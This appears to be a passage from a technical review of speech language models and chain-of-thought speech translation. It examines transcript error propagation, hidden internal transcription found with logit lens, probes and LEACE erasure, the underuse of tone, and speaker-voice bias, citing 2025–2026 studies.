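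Whichever route the noisy version uses, the test favors it in two ways. First, the same method produced the false passages for both training and testing, so the model may have learned to spot the kind of fluent but irrelevant text that Gemini inserts. Second, real recognition errors tend to sound more like what was said. "Sun shines" sounds nothing like "crust is", whereas "sheep" is a common error because the sound gives only weak evidence against it.

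The other problem is that an experimenter planted these errors alongside a recording that the model could recognise correctly. When a CoT model writes "sheep" on its own, it has already misrecognised the sound. To translate correctly, it must then get the right word from the same sound through the same network.

Kudryavtsev, Borodin and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts*, offer some evidence that the source of a transcript matters. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash correct transcripts with and without the recording. Adding the audio increased the number of repairs to transcripts from a separate recogniser, but reduced it for Gemini's own drafts. The prompts with and without audio also differed, so the audio may not explain the whole difference, but a second pass over the same recording may well produce the same mistake. In ordinary translation, the noisy version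 scored only 0.37 xCOMET points higher than its own self-cascade, either because it repaired few of its own errors or because it made few to begin with.

### What repair costs the reader

Noisy training makes the translation more reliable but the transcript less informative about it. For example, two imaginary models might each transcribe and translate 1,000 sentences, making recognition errors that change the meaning of 100. The first model always translates its transcript. It produces 100 wrong translations, and someone with the recordings can find the cause of each one in the transcript. The second model uses the audio to translate 70 of the 100 correctly, but it also misinterprets the sound and departs from five correct transcripts, so it produces 35 wrong translations.

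A listener would clearly prefer the second model, but its work is harder to check. A wrong transcript always means a wrong translation with the first model, but only 30% of the time with the second. The second model also makes five translation errors where the transcript is entirely correct.

Sperber and colleagues noted in 2020 that remedies for error propagation often weaken the transcript's influence on the translation, while consistency requires the two to depend strongly on each other. They were concerned with the user's experience, but the same conflict arises when a transcript is meant to show where the translation came from. The base version of SalamandraTA produced a transcript that was useful for this purpose because its translations followed the transcript closely, but this also let transcript errors carry through, which CoT was supposed to prevent.

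Noisy training also limits what a user can change by editing the transcript. The nearly flat curve means that false words had little effect on the translation, and to the model, an edit that contradicts the recording is no different from a false word. Correcting "sheep" to "ship" when the speaker said "ship" avoids this problem because the edit matches the audio. But if the speaker said "Tuesday" by mistake and the user changes it to "Thursday", a model trained this way may well translate "Tuesday".

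Telling the model how reliable the transcript is could help. In *Whisper-UT*, Xiao, Wiesner and colleagues (2025) adapted OpenAI's recogniser Whisper to translate from both the audio and a transcript. During training, they replaced some words in the transcript with similar ones and put a token before the altered text, so that the model could rely more on the audio when the token is present and more on the transcript when it is absent. A developer could then add the token to the model's own transcripts and leave it out once a user has checked them. But the replacement words were similar in the model's internal representation of vocabulary, not necessarily in sound, so this training may not cover typical recognition errors either.

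Another option is to make the repair in writing. The model would write a transcript, correct it against the recording, and translate the corrected text with the audio removed. A reader could then see "sheep" become "ship" before "Schiff" appeared. The audio is important for the correction step. Kudryavtsev and colleagues found that when Gemini 2.5 Flash corrected its own drafts from text alone, it introduced errors into 13% to 32% of the transcripts that had been right, compared with 1% to 3% when it had the recording. As in a cascade, the translation step sees only the corrected transcript, so it can't use the audio to pick up intonation or fix errors that the correction step missed.

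### Blame when two routes lead to the output

In a cascade, correcting the transcript and translating again shows whether recognition or translation caused an error. In a CoT model, the audio can cause the same error a second time. Take a speaker whose accent makes "ship" sound like "sheep", and a model that responds as follows:

| Transcript | German noun with audio | German noun without audio |
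|---|---|---|
| "They sold the sheep" (the model's own) | Schaf | Schaf |
| "They sold the ship" (corrected) | Schaf | Schiff |

The model produces "Schiff" only when the transcript is corrected and the audio is removed. The wrong transcript and the audio are each enough to cause the error, so neither can be singled out as the cause. A developer who only corrected the transcript would record a translation failure, although the model translates "They sold the ship" correctly without the audio. In a cascade, the translation step never receives the audio, so only the right-hand column applies, and correcting the transcript fixes the translation.

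This uncertainty also affects the totals. Suppose a CoT model makes 100 wrong translations, and correcting the transcripts fixes 50. Removing the audio as well fixes another 15. In five of these 15, the model's own transcript was right, so the audio alone had misled it. In the other ten, the transcript was wrong, as with the sentence in the table, and any rule for dividing them between the transcript and the bypass would be arbitrary. The remaining 35 look like translation failures, though some may need intonation, which was lost when the audio was removed.

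Removing the audio also changes the model's task. The base version of SalamandraTA scored 0.3 xCOMET points higher as a self-cascade than with CoT, so a few of the 15 might have changed for reasons unrelated to the sound.

The count of 100 excludes sentences in which the model misrecognised a word but used the audio to translate correctly anyway. Such cases may be common in a CoT model trained on noisy transcripts, and a developer will find them only by checking the transcripts of translations that nobody complained about.

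## Do speech models transcribe internally without being asked?

A speech model may turn sound into words in its hidden states even when its response contains no transcript. If it does this reliably, asking it to write a transcript may change little about how it reaches an answer, and a researcher with access to its internals could read the words there instead. Two studies from 2026 looked for this hidden text, but both used models that answer or continue speech directly, so their results apply only indirectly to models that write a transcript first.

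### Cascades in disguise

In February 2026 Billa, who also ran the tests with conflicting transcripts, proposed the *cascade equivalence hypothesis*. It holds that when a transcript is enough to solve a task, a speech language model behaves like a recogniser followed by a text model. Let A be the audio, T its transcript (not the translation, as in earlier formulas) and Y the correct answer. A transcript is enough when

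I(A; Y | T) ≈ 0

The left side is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much information the audio adds about the answer once we know the transcript. It is close to zero for "What is this news item about?" and can be large for "Is the speaker being sarcastic?"

The condition describes only the task, so a model could solve such a task by a quite different method and still get the right answers. Billa therefore compared each speech model, answer by answer, with a matched-backbone cascade, which uses the same language model as the speech model. Ultravox contains Llama-3.1-8B, so in its cascade Whisper transcribed the speech and the same Llama model answered from the transcript.

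The measure of agreement was Cohen's kappa,

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is how often two systems give the same answer and p_e is how often they would do so by chance. On AG News, which sorts news items into four topics, Ultravox and its cascade had a kappa of 0.93. With equally common topics, that means the same label for about 95 items in 100. Two systems that were each right 87% of the time and made unrelated mistakes would reach only about 0.68. The mistakes of Ultravox and its cascade were clearly related, with a score of 0.96 on Billa's measure of shared wrong answers.

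Qwen2-Audio's outputs agreed less with those of its own cascade, with kappas from 0.54 to 0.85. Both speech models use a Whisper audio encoder, so a shared encoder doesn't guarantee that a model will behave like a cascade.

Billa then added noise. At 0 dB, where the noise is as loud as the speech, the cascades lost 0.5 to 4.2 points of accuracy and the single models lost 3.9 to 12.7. Single models' leads on clean audio reversed by as much as 7.6 points. If these models contain a hidden recogniser, it handles noise less well than Whisper, and a developer can't replace it separately. But Whisper is known for handling noise well, so a cascade with a weaker recogniser might not have kept its advantage.

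Another comparison fits the hypothesis less well. In *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence*, Hsu, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen2.5-Omni on spoken questions whose answers depend only on the words. On a set of reasoning tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, it scored 59.9%, and a cascade with the same language model scored 67.4%. On SpeechMMLU, a spoken version of MMLU, Qwen2.5-Omni did better, scoring 70.2% to the cascade's 59.2%. The cascade gave its language model the questions in a different format, which may explain part of the gap. Still, differences this large show that the two designs can behave differently even on tasks that can be solved from a transcript.

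### Looking for words inside the model

Similar answers can't show what happens inside Ultravox, so Billa looked for text in its hidden states. The *logit lens* uses the model's own output layer to do this:

1. Run the model on a recording and take the hidden state h at one audio position, after a layer somewhere in the middle.
2. Apply the final normalisation and the output matrix W_out, which the model normally uses only after its last layer.
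3. Read off the words with the highest probability.

The probability of word x is softmax(W_out · Norm(h))ₓ. For a recording of "They sold the ship", a researcher would compute these probabilities at the positions for the last word and check whether "ship" ranks near the top.

A *probe* is a small model that a researcher trains to predict something, such as a letter, from the hidden states of a speech model, which stays unchanged. Because the probe learns its own mapping from those states, it can find information that the output layer can't. But this shows only that the information is present, since a probe could recover the word "ship" from a state that the model never uses.

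Billa's lens score is the share of decoded tokens that appear in the correct transcript, regardless of order. The probe score is the share of characters that a probe recovers by assigning letters to short slices of sound.

| Layer | Lens, Ultravox | Lens, Qwen2-Audio | Probe, Ultravox | Probe, Qwen2-Audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000 | 0.002 | 0.03 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.00 | 0.49 |
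| 16 | 0.012 | 0.013 | 0.07 | 0.51 |
| 24 | 0.149 | 0.135 | 0.11 | 0.43 |
| 31 | 0.342 | 0.218 | 0.20 | 0.29 |

The lens shows text emerging in both models from about layer 20, more strongly in Ultravox. At layer 31, the lens decoded "the House of Commons in July" from a recording about the House of Commons on 27 April 1992. The decoded text is recognisably related to the speech but has the wrong date. The score counts words like "the" as correct if they appear anywhere in the transcript, so some matches happen by chance.

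The probe gives almost the opposite result, with much more text in Qwen2-Audio, and the most in its early and middle layers. Billa concludes that Qwen2-Audio's encoder already supplies something close to text, while Ultravox builds it up gradually. That seems plausible, but *Modality Collapse as Mismatched Decoding* (2026), also by Billa, used probes for whole words and found that the language model roughly doubled the word information in both systems. So in Qwen2-Audio, letters became harder to recover through the layers while words became easier. How much text a probe detects in a layer therefore depends on the form of text the researcher looks for.

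### Giving the hidden text to a second model

If Ultravox answers from the hidden text, another copy of its language model should be able to answer from that text too. Billa tested this with an "implicit cascade". The lens decoded text from layer 31 of Ultravox, and a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B received that text with the original question.

| Task | Agreement of the implicit cascade with Ultravox | Agreement of the Whisper cascade with Ultravox | Accuracy, implicit cascade | Accuracy, Ultravox |
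|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic of a news item (AG News) | 0.943 | 0.933 | 88.1% | 86.7% |
| Positive or negative sentiment (SST-2) | 0.141 | 0.737 | 51.3% | 84.2% |
| Commonsense questions (CSQA) | 0.253 | 0.800 | 33.1% | 66.9% |
| Emotion in conversation (MELD) | 0.154 | 0.556 | 22.4% | 42.1% |

On news topics, the decoded text reproduced Ultravox's labels slightly better than Whisper's transcripts did, although only about a third of the decoded tokens matched the correct transcript. A word such as "football" or "stocks" is often enough to identify the topic. The second model did little better than guessing on sentiment, which can depend on a single "not".

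Ultravox itself judged sentiment correctly 84.2% of the time, so it must have used information missing from the decoded text. It may represent "not" in a form that the lens does not detect, or use states from earlier layers. The success on news topics does not show that Ultravox used the decoded text to answer. Another system could identify the topic from a list of keywords in the recording, even if those keywords played no part in Ultravox's decision.

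### Erasing the words

To test whether the model needs the hidden text, Billa removed it using LEACE, a method that erases a concept from hidden states with the smallest possible edit. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), who introduced LEACE, proved that no linear classifier can do better than a constant guess if and only if every class has the same average state. LEACE therefore changes the states to make these averages equal.

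Suppose each state has two numbers, and states for "ship" average (3, 1) while those for "sheep" average (1, 1). Only the first number separates the words. If the two numbers are otherwise unrelated, LEACE sets the first to 2 in every state. If they tend to rise and fall together, it sets the first to the value predicted from the second, which preserves more of the original state.

Real states have thousands of numbers, so the method works in three steps:

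1. Rescale the states so that they vary equally in every direction and no two directions are correlated. This is called whitening.
2. Remove the directions that vary with the concept.
3. Undo the rescaling.

The formula is r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ), where x is a state, μ is the average state, W does the whitening, P picks out the directions linked to the concept, and W⁺ reverses the whitening.

Billa erased several kinds of information at nine layers at once. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with guessing rates for comparison.

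| Erased | Directions | Ultravox: topic | Ultravox: sentiment | Ultravox: common sense | Qwen2-Audio: topic | Qwen2-Audio: sentiment | Qwen2-Audio: common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 82.9 | 86.1 | 70.4 | 80.6 | 83.0 | 63.6 |
| Text | 159 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Letters in sequence | 49 | 9.0 | 63.8 | 44.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Letter counts | 48 | 5.9 | 19.4 | 19.6 | 20.1 | 35.5 | 6.5 |
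| Loudness and pitch | 2 | 70.0 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 75.1 | 79.1 | 57.1 |
| Random directions | 159 | 78.9 | 84.6 | 58.6 | 74.0 | 79.5 | 51.0 |
| *Guessing* | – | 25 | 50 | 20 | 25 | 50 | 20 |

Billa concludes that text representations are causally necessary, because erasing them destroyed performance while erasing the same number of random directions mostly did not. The random control gives this conclusion some support. Both models can still function with 159 directions removed at nine layers, so the collapse depends on which directions are removed.

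But the zeros are too low to support the conclusion as stated. A model that had lost only the words of the recording could still guess "positive" or "negative" and be right about half the time. A score of 0% means the model either gave the wrong answer every time or, far more likely, stopped giving valid answers. A language model probably uses many of the same directions to represent the words it is about to write, so the erasure may have destroyed its ability to answer at all. In that case, the experiment can't show whether the model needed a hidden transcript.

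Belrose and colleagues' own experiments show a similar problem. They erased information about parts of speech from text models and measured how poorly the models then predicted text. For the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, the error rose from 0.64 to 3.57 bits per byte, while random erasure raised it only to 0.66. A baseline that predicts from word frequency alone has an error of 2.66. Erasing a concept can therefore leave a model worse off than having no context at all, even when random erasure does little harm, which suggests damage beyond the concept itself.

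The random control also matches only the number of directions erased, not how much the states vary along them or how heavily the model relies on them. In Ultravox, removing the two directions for loudness and pitch lowered accuracy on news topics more than removing 159 random ones did. Random erasure also lowered both models' scores on commonsense questions by about 12 points.

The Ultravox row for letters in sequence may be the most informative. Accuracy fell to 63.8% on sentiment and 44.9% on common sense, both well above guessing, so the model was still answering. We would expect a partial loss like this if the model used some of the erased text. However, the probe this eraser is based on recovered almost no letters from Ultravox's early layers, so it's unclear how much text there was to remove.

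In *Modality Collapse*, Billa ran a gentler test, removing directions only once, from the adapter's output, and reporting the share of variation each removal took away. The test measured the change in the model's loss, a measure of how poorly it predicts the right text. "Text-aligned" directions are those along which the states for ordinary text also vary substantially.

| Removed | Ultravox: variation removed | Ultravox: change in loss | Qwen2-Audio: variation removed | Qwen2-Audio: change in loss |
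|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directions specific to audio | 63.6% | −1.4% | 97.6% | −0.1% |
| Text-aligned directions | 29.4% | −0.3% | 1.8% | +1.0% |
| Random directions | 2.8% | +0.3% | 0.1% | +0.2% |

In Qwen2-Audio, removing audio-specific variation, which made up nearly all of the total, did no harm, while removing the 1.8% that was text-aligned did. This is better evidence that the model relies on text-like information than the zeros, because the model kept working. Ultravox didn't show this pattern. Removing its text-aligned directions slightly improved the loss, even though Ultravox behaves more like a cascade. The test covered only 11 directions at one point in the model, and a text-aligned direction need not correspond to any particular word, so it doesn't refute the erasure result. But it does make a complete collapse a less convincing measure of how much Ultravox depends on text.

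Erasing loudness and pitch raises related problems. Billa's probes found that both remain readable in the last layers, but erasing them lowered Ultravox's accuracy by only 3.1 points on emotion and 4.0 on sarcasm. Billa takes this as a sign that the model has acoustic information but doesn't use it. However, Ultravox started at 57.2% on sarcasm, a task with two possible answers, so it had little accuracy to lose. For Qwen2-Audio, erasing loudness and pitch lowered emotion accuracy by 18.0 points, but erasing random directions lowered it by 24.4, so the 18.0-point drop can't be attributed to the loss of acoustic information. The acoustic eraser also removed some of the text information, which shows that the two are hard to separate in that model.

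Researchers can avoid some of this damage by replacing information instead of deleting it. *Activation patching* copies hidden states from one run of a model into another and checks whether the output changes. *Beyond Text Following* (2026) applied it to models that had switched to a wrong answer because a text contradicted the recording. Copying the state from the position just before the answer restored the response that the audio supported, with an average score of 0.81, but copying the states at the audio positions restored nothing. That second result may be partly unavoidable, because if the recording comes before the text, the states at its positions are the same in both runs. *Represented but Ignored* (2026) uses the same method to study intonation. No comparable test has replaced a model's internal representation of "ship" with one of "sheep" to see whether the answer changes to match.

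### Hidden text without transcription training

Ultravox and Qwen2-Audio are built to answer spoken questions in text, so finding text inside them is not very surprising. In *Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text*, Sternberg, Maimon and Adi (2026) studied models that take in speech and continue it as speech, and that were not trained to transcribe.

The training data mixed speech and text within a sentence. A sequence might begin with the written words "the monkey climbed", continue with codes for the sound of the next few words, and end with the written word "tree". Each word appeared as either sound or text, never both, and the model only had to predict what came next. The researchers still needed transcripts with timings to build these sequences. Predicting a written "tree" after spoken words also rewards a model for relating sound to text, even though it is never trained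 to transcribe the speech it has just received.

Sternberg and colleagues first applied the logit lens to a model that takes in and produces speech, based on Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters. Speech codes had most of the probability in the first layers, written words had most of it from about layer 2 to layer 25, and speech codes had most of it again in the last few layers.

They then checked whether this text matched the speech, using the logit lens, a probe and a *latent lens*. The latent lens compares the hidden state for a spoken word with the model's average states for written words and lists the closest. A word counted as recovered if it was among the top ten candidates at any position within the spoken word, in any layer.

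In 2,100 natural recordings from seven collections, the logit lens recovered 71.7% of the words, the latent lens 40.3% and the probe 89.4%. A baseline test using unrelated words of similar frequency produced false matches 6.3% of the time for the latent lens and 8.2% for the probe. This baseline makes the evidence for hidden text stronger than Billa's overlap scores, which don't correct for common words.

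The standard for recovery was generous, however. On the team's 282 synthesised prompts, the logit lens recovered 61.9% of words, but this fell to 33.9% when they looked only at the last position within each spoken word, and to 37.2% when they required the correct word to be the top candidate. A person reading hidden states without knowing the answer would have to choose among ten candidates at each of many positions and layers.

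### What the training needs

The team trained seven versions of the Llama model to find out where the hidden text comes from. The table shows the percentage of words that the logit lens recovered among its top ten predictions on the synthesised prompts.

| Starting point | Training data | Current word | Next word | Answer to the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text model | One-third mixed sequences | 48.8 | 15.3 | 26.4 |
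| Text model | Two-thirds mixed | 49.1 | 15.8 | 24.0 |
| Text model | Five-sixths mixed | 2.7 | 1.7 | 4.0 |
| Text model | Speech and text, never mixed | 3.8 | 3.3 | 0.0 |
| Text model | Speech only | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Random weights | Speech and text, never mixed | 5.8 | 6.7 | 4.8 |
| Random weights | One-third mixed | 2.2 | 5.8 | 7.2 |

Hidden transcription became strong only when the model both started from a text model and trained on mixed sequences. But when five-sixths of the training data was mixed, the signal almost disappeared. Sternberg and colleagues suggest that such heavy mixing leaves too little ordinary speech and text. They used only the logit lens for these comparisons, so a weak signal could also mean that a model represents the words in a form its output layer can't decode. Billa's probe seems to show this in the early layers of Qwen2-Audio.

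Models with stronger hidden transcription also tended to score higher on a test of factual knowledge. The test measured how often a model gave a higher probability to a true spoken statement, such as one calling a banana yellow, than to a false version. Across models, this accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.70 with how well the current word could be recovered from the hidden states. Starting from a good text model could easily improve both, and the researchers treat the result as an association. They state that their methods show which information is accessible in the hidden states, not whether the model uses it.

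### Words nobody has said

The last column of the table suggests that hidden text is difficult to read as a transcript because it can include words nobody said. When the model received the spoken prompt "The capital of the United Kingdom is", the logit lens showed "London" in its middle layers. In the team's strongest model, an earlier release, the correct answer was among the top ten candidates for 41.6% of prompts.

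*Overcoming State Inertia in Full-Duplex Spoken Language Models via Activation Steering* (2026) gives a similar example from a dialogue model that was still receiving the user's speech. When the user had said "pros and", the lens decoded "cons" before the user said it.

The text decoded from a speech model's hidden states mixes words the model has recognised with words it expects. Sternberg and colleagues did not find that models consistently transcribe before predicting. If a researcher finds "ship" in the hidden states during "They sold the ship", the word may come from the sound or from a guess based on the earlier words. The researcher can test this by playing a recording of the same sentence with "sheep" instead and checking whether the decoded word changes.

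Hidden text can also be wrong. The lens decoded the word "lime" first as "lie" and then as "line". For longer words, it often found a shorter word that sounds like the beginning, such as "pack" for "Pakistan", before the full word appeared. A written transcript shows the model's final word, but in the hidden states "lie", "line" and "lime" may all be readable at different positions, with nothing to mark one of them as final.

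Text-like states don't have to contain a transcript. Hsu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Is Text All You Need?*, built a speech model whose adapter could pass on only blends of the language model's existing word vectors, 16 for each slice of sound. The model transcribed clear read speech with a word error rate of 3.98% and also identified the speaker's emotion in 84.3% of test recordings. The choice of words in each blend was enough to reveal the emotion, although it didn't spell out anything the speaker had said. A researcher who read the vocabulary items in this model's input as a transcript would miss the function of some of them.

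### What a written transcript could add

If the streaming dialogue model of Arora and colleagues transcribes speech internally, that would help explain why it gave its best replies when it skipped the written transcript. A model that already represents the user's words might gain little by writing them out. This explanation is a guess, because nobody has looked for internal transcription in that model.

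On some tasks, though, written words add something that hidden ones don't. In *Entity Binding Failures in Speech LLM Reasoning*, Hsu, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested two speech models on spoken "web of lies" puzzles. In these, one person tells the truth, each later person says something about the one before, and the model has to decide whether the last person is truthful. The models answered 86.8% and 91.6% correctly from text, but only 52.8% and 50.8% from speech, little better than guessing.

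Instructing the models to list the people, write down each claim and then reason through the chain raised the scores on speech to 69.2% and 75.2%. Allowing longer answers alone raised scores by at most 0.2 points across all four kinds of puzzle. Telling one model to think step by step raised its score on web of lies by only 2.4 points. The written names didn't have to be correct. In one example, the model wrote "Cass" for "Ka" and "Ignatia" for "Inga" and still reached the right answer, because it used each name consistently.

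The words may be present in the hidden states but not in a form that supports several steps of reasoning. The comparison of Qwen2.5-Omni with its cascade also suggests this. Hsu and colleagues found that the model's states for spoken and written questions became similar in the middle layers, but its preference for the right answer over the wrong ones still differed between speech and text in the late layers. Of 178 reasoning questions that it answered correctly from text and wrongly from speech, 123 had a correct transcript from a separate recogniser. The words in those 123 recordings were evidently clear enough to recognise, but the model did not use them as well as it used text.

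Translation needs less of this bookkeeping than a logic puzzle, so writing may help less there. CoT translation models do meet the conditions under which hidden text appeared. SalamandraTA, for example, also began as a text model and received speech as codes, and it trained directly on transcription. Such a model probably represents the spoken words internally before it writes any of them.

In that case, a CoT model would have two transcripts, and a user could edit only one. Suppose the model recognises "ship" as "sheep" internally and then writes "They sold the sheep". Correcting the written word leaves the hidden "sheep" at the audio positions, where the translation step can still use it. That would produce the "Schaf" described earlier, which correcting the transcript alone did not fix. The base version of SalamandraTA mostly followed its written transcript, so a hidden transcript doesn't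 always override the written one.

The internal and written transcripts could also disagree. A model might represent "ship" internally but write "sheep" because earlier sentences were about a farm. A developer could use the logit lens or a probe to flag such cases for checking, but would need access to the model's internals and a way to clean up the decoded text. *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability* (2025) shows one way to do this for a text model that wrote its reasoning in a simple letter-substitution code. The logit lens recovered English words from the middle and later layers, and a small language model turned them into readable paragraphs. That last step is risky with speech, because a language model that turns "House of Commons in July" into a fluent sentence cannot restore the original date in April, and the fluent sentence would hide the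 error.

Activation patching could show which of the two transcripts, written or internal, the translation depends on. An experimenter would record "They sold the ship" and "They sold the sheep" with the same voice and timing, and fix the written transcript as "They sold the ship" in both runs. They would then copy the middle-layer states at the audio positions for "sheep" into the run for "ship". If the German noun changed to "Schaf", information at those positions would have overridden the written word. If it stayed "Schiff", the experimenter could repeat the test, changing the written word and leaving the hidden states alone. Because the copied states would also contain acoustic details besides the word, the experimenter should also copy states from a second recording of "ship" as a control and confirm that the noun stayed the same.

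## What a transcript leaves out

The Italian for "I have become a student" uses "diventato" if the speaker is a man and "diventata" if the speaker is a woman. An accurate English transcript is the same for both. If a model reliably picks the right form when the words don't reveal the speaker's gender, it must be using the voice.

*Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (Conti, Fucci and colleagues, 2025) traced this choice in direct models that translate English into Spanish, French and Italian. The main model got 77% to 81% of the feminine words right and 91% to 94% of the masculine ones. Without the audio, its decoder was strongly biased toward masculine forms, which means that many of its feminine forms must have depended on the recording. The team then hid parts of the spectrogram, a picture of the frequencies present at each moment. Hiding between 1% and 20% of the most influential features flipped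 the gender in 37% to 47% of examples. The model relied partly on the sound of first-person pronouns such as "I".

This is causal evidence that a voice can change a translation without changing a word of the transcript. It is less clear how often this happens in CoT speech models. A second design in the same experiments got only 39% to 50% of the feminine words right. In *Different Speech Translation Models Encode and Translate Speaker Gender Differently*, Fucci, Gaido and colleagues (2025) found that when an adapter connects a speech encoder to a text translation model, most of the information about gender is lost at the adapter. CoT speech models usually have an adapter too.

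### Emotion in the words and in the sound

An actor can say "It's eleven o'clock" happily, angrily or fearfully, and the transcript will be the same. *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports results from LISTEN, a benchmark that includes recordings like this. The researchers asked five speech models to choose the speaker's emotion from a list, first from the audio alone and then from the audio with its transcript. Another part of the benchmark used sarcastic lines from television, where the words suggest one emotion and the voice another. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

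| Model | Neutral words, audio | Neutral words, audio and transcript | Sarcasm, audio | Sarcasm, audio and transcript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 34.0 | 19.8 | 38.5 | 39.1 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 29.3 | 25.3 | 37.4 | 39.1 |
| Baichuan-Omni-1.5 | 16.5 | 15.2 | 36.0 | 36.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.6 | 24.6 | 35.8 | 38.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.9 | 41.7 | 36.9 | 42.6 |
| *Always choosing the most common emotion* | 16.9 | 16.9 | 39.0 | 39.0 |

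A model that has both the audio and a transcript is in much the same position as a CoT model that has just finished transcribing. On neutral sentences, adding the transcript made four of the five models worse, and Qwen2.5-Omni lost 14 points. The neutral words probably made it more likely to answer "neutral". But the questions also changed from asking about the voice to asking about the voice and words together, which may explain part of the drop. The fifth model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, improved, so having a transcript doesn't necessarily stop a model from using the voice.

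On sarcasm, no model working from audio alone beat a fixed guess. Chen and colleagues also calculated how often each model would be right if it gave its usual mix of answers at random. This baseline is Σ pᵢqᵢ, where pᵢ is how often the model gives answer i and qᵢ is the share of recordings for which that answer is correct. With audio and transcript, the baseline was 23.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, well below its actual score. For Baichuan-Omni it was 32.0%, so most of that model's 36.0% score could come from favouring common answers. Most of the models' answers to sarcastic lines were "ridicule" or "frustration". Chen and colleagues conclude that the models detect a conflict between words and voice but can't identify which emotion the speaker means.

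### Three ways to get the tone wrong

A wrong answer about tone could have at least three causes. The audio encoder may lose the tone, so the language model never receives it. The language model may receive the tone but represent it incorrectly, such as representing an angry voice as a calm one. Or it may represent the tone correctly and still not use it fully in its answer. In *Represented but Ignored*, Peng and Nuchged tried to distinguish these causes in four audio models. They used recordings in which the same speaker says the same or nearly the same words as a question and as a statement, or with different emotions.

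Probes on the encoder and adapter tested whether the tone reached the language model. The logit lens then tested whether the right category was readable just before the answer. To find out how much of it the models used, the researchers compared three conditions:

1. The model receives only the transcript. This is the baseline.
2. The model receives the recording.
3. The model receives the transcript and a written statement of the tone. This is the reference.

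They measured recall, the share of clips in a category that the model identifies correctly, and calculated

recovery = (recording − baseline) / (reference − baseline).

Suppose a model recognises 20% of the questions from the transcript, 80% when the prompt states that the speaker is asking something, and 41% from the recording. The recording adds 21 percentage points to the transcript score and the written cue adds 60, so the model's recovery is 21/60, or 35%.

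| Model | Question or statement | Emotion, CREMA-D recordings | Emotion, VESUS recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 36% | 48% | 24% (partly misread) |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 31% | 23% (lost in the encoder) | 16% (lost in the encoder) |
| Audio-Flamingo-3 | 30% | 92% | 43% |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 0% | – (used in training) | 59% |

The tone was readable from the model's internal states in eight of the eleven cases. The model underused it in seven of those eight, all except Audio-Flamingo-3 on CREMA-D. In the most extreme case, DeSTA2.5-Audio's internal states separated questions from statements perfectly, but the model answered "statement" for every recording unless the prompt gave the cue in words.

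The evidence is stronger for emotion than for intonation. For three of the models, a linear probe recovered only 0.23 to 0.41 of a possible 1 bit of information about whether a sentence was a question, and the uncertainty range for Audio-Flamingo-3 included zero. The comparison is also demanding, because its reference is how these models handle words. Peng and Nuchged acknowledge that the same pattern would appear if a model generally gave prosody less weight than words.

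At a recovery of 30% to 50%, tone changes some answers and not others, and a transcript would not show which. A reader could ignore tone if it had no effect on the output, and would at least know to listen for it if it had its full effect. None of these four models wrote a transcript before answering, so the figures may not apply to CoT models, although the small prosody gains that Romero-Díaz and colleagues measured in a CoT translation model suggest a similarly weak influence.

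### Pushing the answer towards the right tone

Readable information might not influence the answer, so Peng and Nuchged changed it to see whether the answer changed too. They took the difference between the model's average states for two tones and added a multiple of it to the state just before the answer, as Cox and colleagues had done with "yes" and "no" answers. This made the matching answer more likely in all 18 combinations of model and contrast. On VESUS, copying in the state from a recording with the opposite tone also moved the answer in the expected direction every time.

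In one case, the push raised Qwen2.5-Omni's recall of angry voices from 36.6% to 100%. But recall counts only the angry recordings, so a model that answered "angry" to everything would also score 100%. A strong enough push also switched the model's answers for some recordings in the other category from right to wrong. The push therefore biases the model towards one tone without restoring its ability to tell the two tones apart.

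A subtler version of the experiment changed only 33 to 102 internal features, at most 0.5% of those a separate network had extracted from the model's states. It raised recall to at least 99% in 17 of the 18 cases, with the same limitation. For emotion, some of these features tracked the loudness of the voice, which suggests they reflect real acoustic cues. The interventions show that this information can affect the model's answer, but not how much it does so when nobody intervenes.

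### The same question in different voices

A speaker's accent or age might also affect a reply. In *The Voice Behind the Words*, Bokkahalli Satish, Minixhofer and colleagues (2026) cloned twelve voices, one male and one female for each of six English accents, and had them all ask the same questions. Two of the three models they tested transcribed every accent about equally well, with word error rates between 5.8% and 9.1%. A language model rated the helpfulness of all 2,880 replies from 1 to 5 without any information about the speaker. Replies to the Eastern European woman averaged 3.15, compared with 3.62 for the southern British woman.

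Accent had no significant overall effect on the ratings (p = 0.33). But eighteen human raters, who chose the best and worst of four replies at a time, judged replies to Eastern European and Chinese accents significantly less helpful than replies to American ones. Each combination of accent and gender had only one voice, so the cause could be a particular speaker or a flaw in the voice cloning. The largest gap between accents, 0.59 points, came from LFM2-Audio, the model that transcribed badly. The gap was 0.14 for Qwen3-Omni, which transcribed best. These results are therefore weaker evidence of a bypass than the overall gap suggests.

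In *Personalization Without Stereotyping* (2026), Ambilduke, Brun and colleagues had eight speech models choose between a stereotyped and an anti-stereotyped continuation, given either the speaker's audio or only the transcript. Using the audio raised stereotyped choices by an average of 4 points for elderly speakers and 2.1 for women. Most of the stereotyping was present with the transcript alone, and the researchers attribute it to the underlying language model. *VoiceBBQ* (2025) found that the speaker's gender and accent affected LLaMA-Omni's answers but hardly affected Qwen2-Audio's.

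Stating the speaker's age in the prompt had a much larger effect, raising stereotyped choices about elderly speakers by another 20.1 points on average. Qwen3-Omni already recognised 88.1% of elderly voices, but its choices were close to balanced until the prompt stated the age. As with tone, the model could detect a cue in the voice but made little use of it until it appeared as text.

### Emotion in a spoken reply

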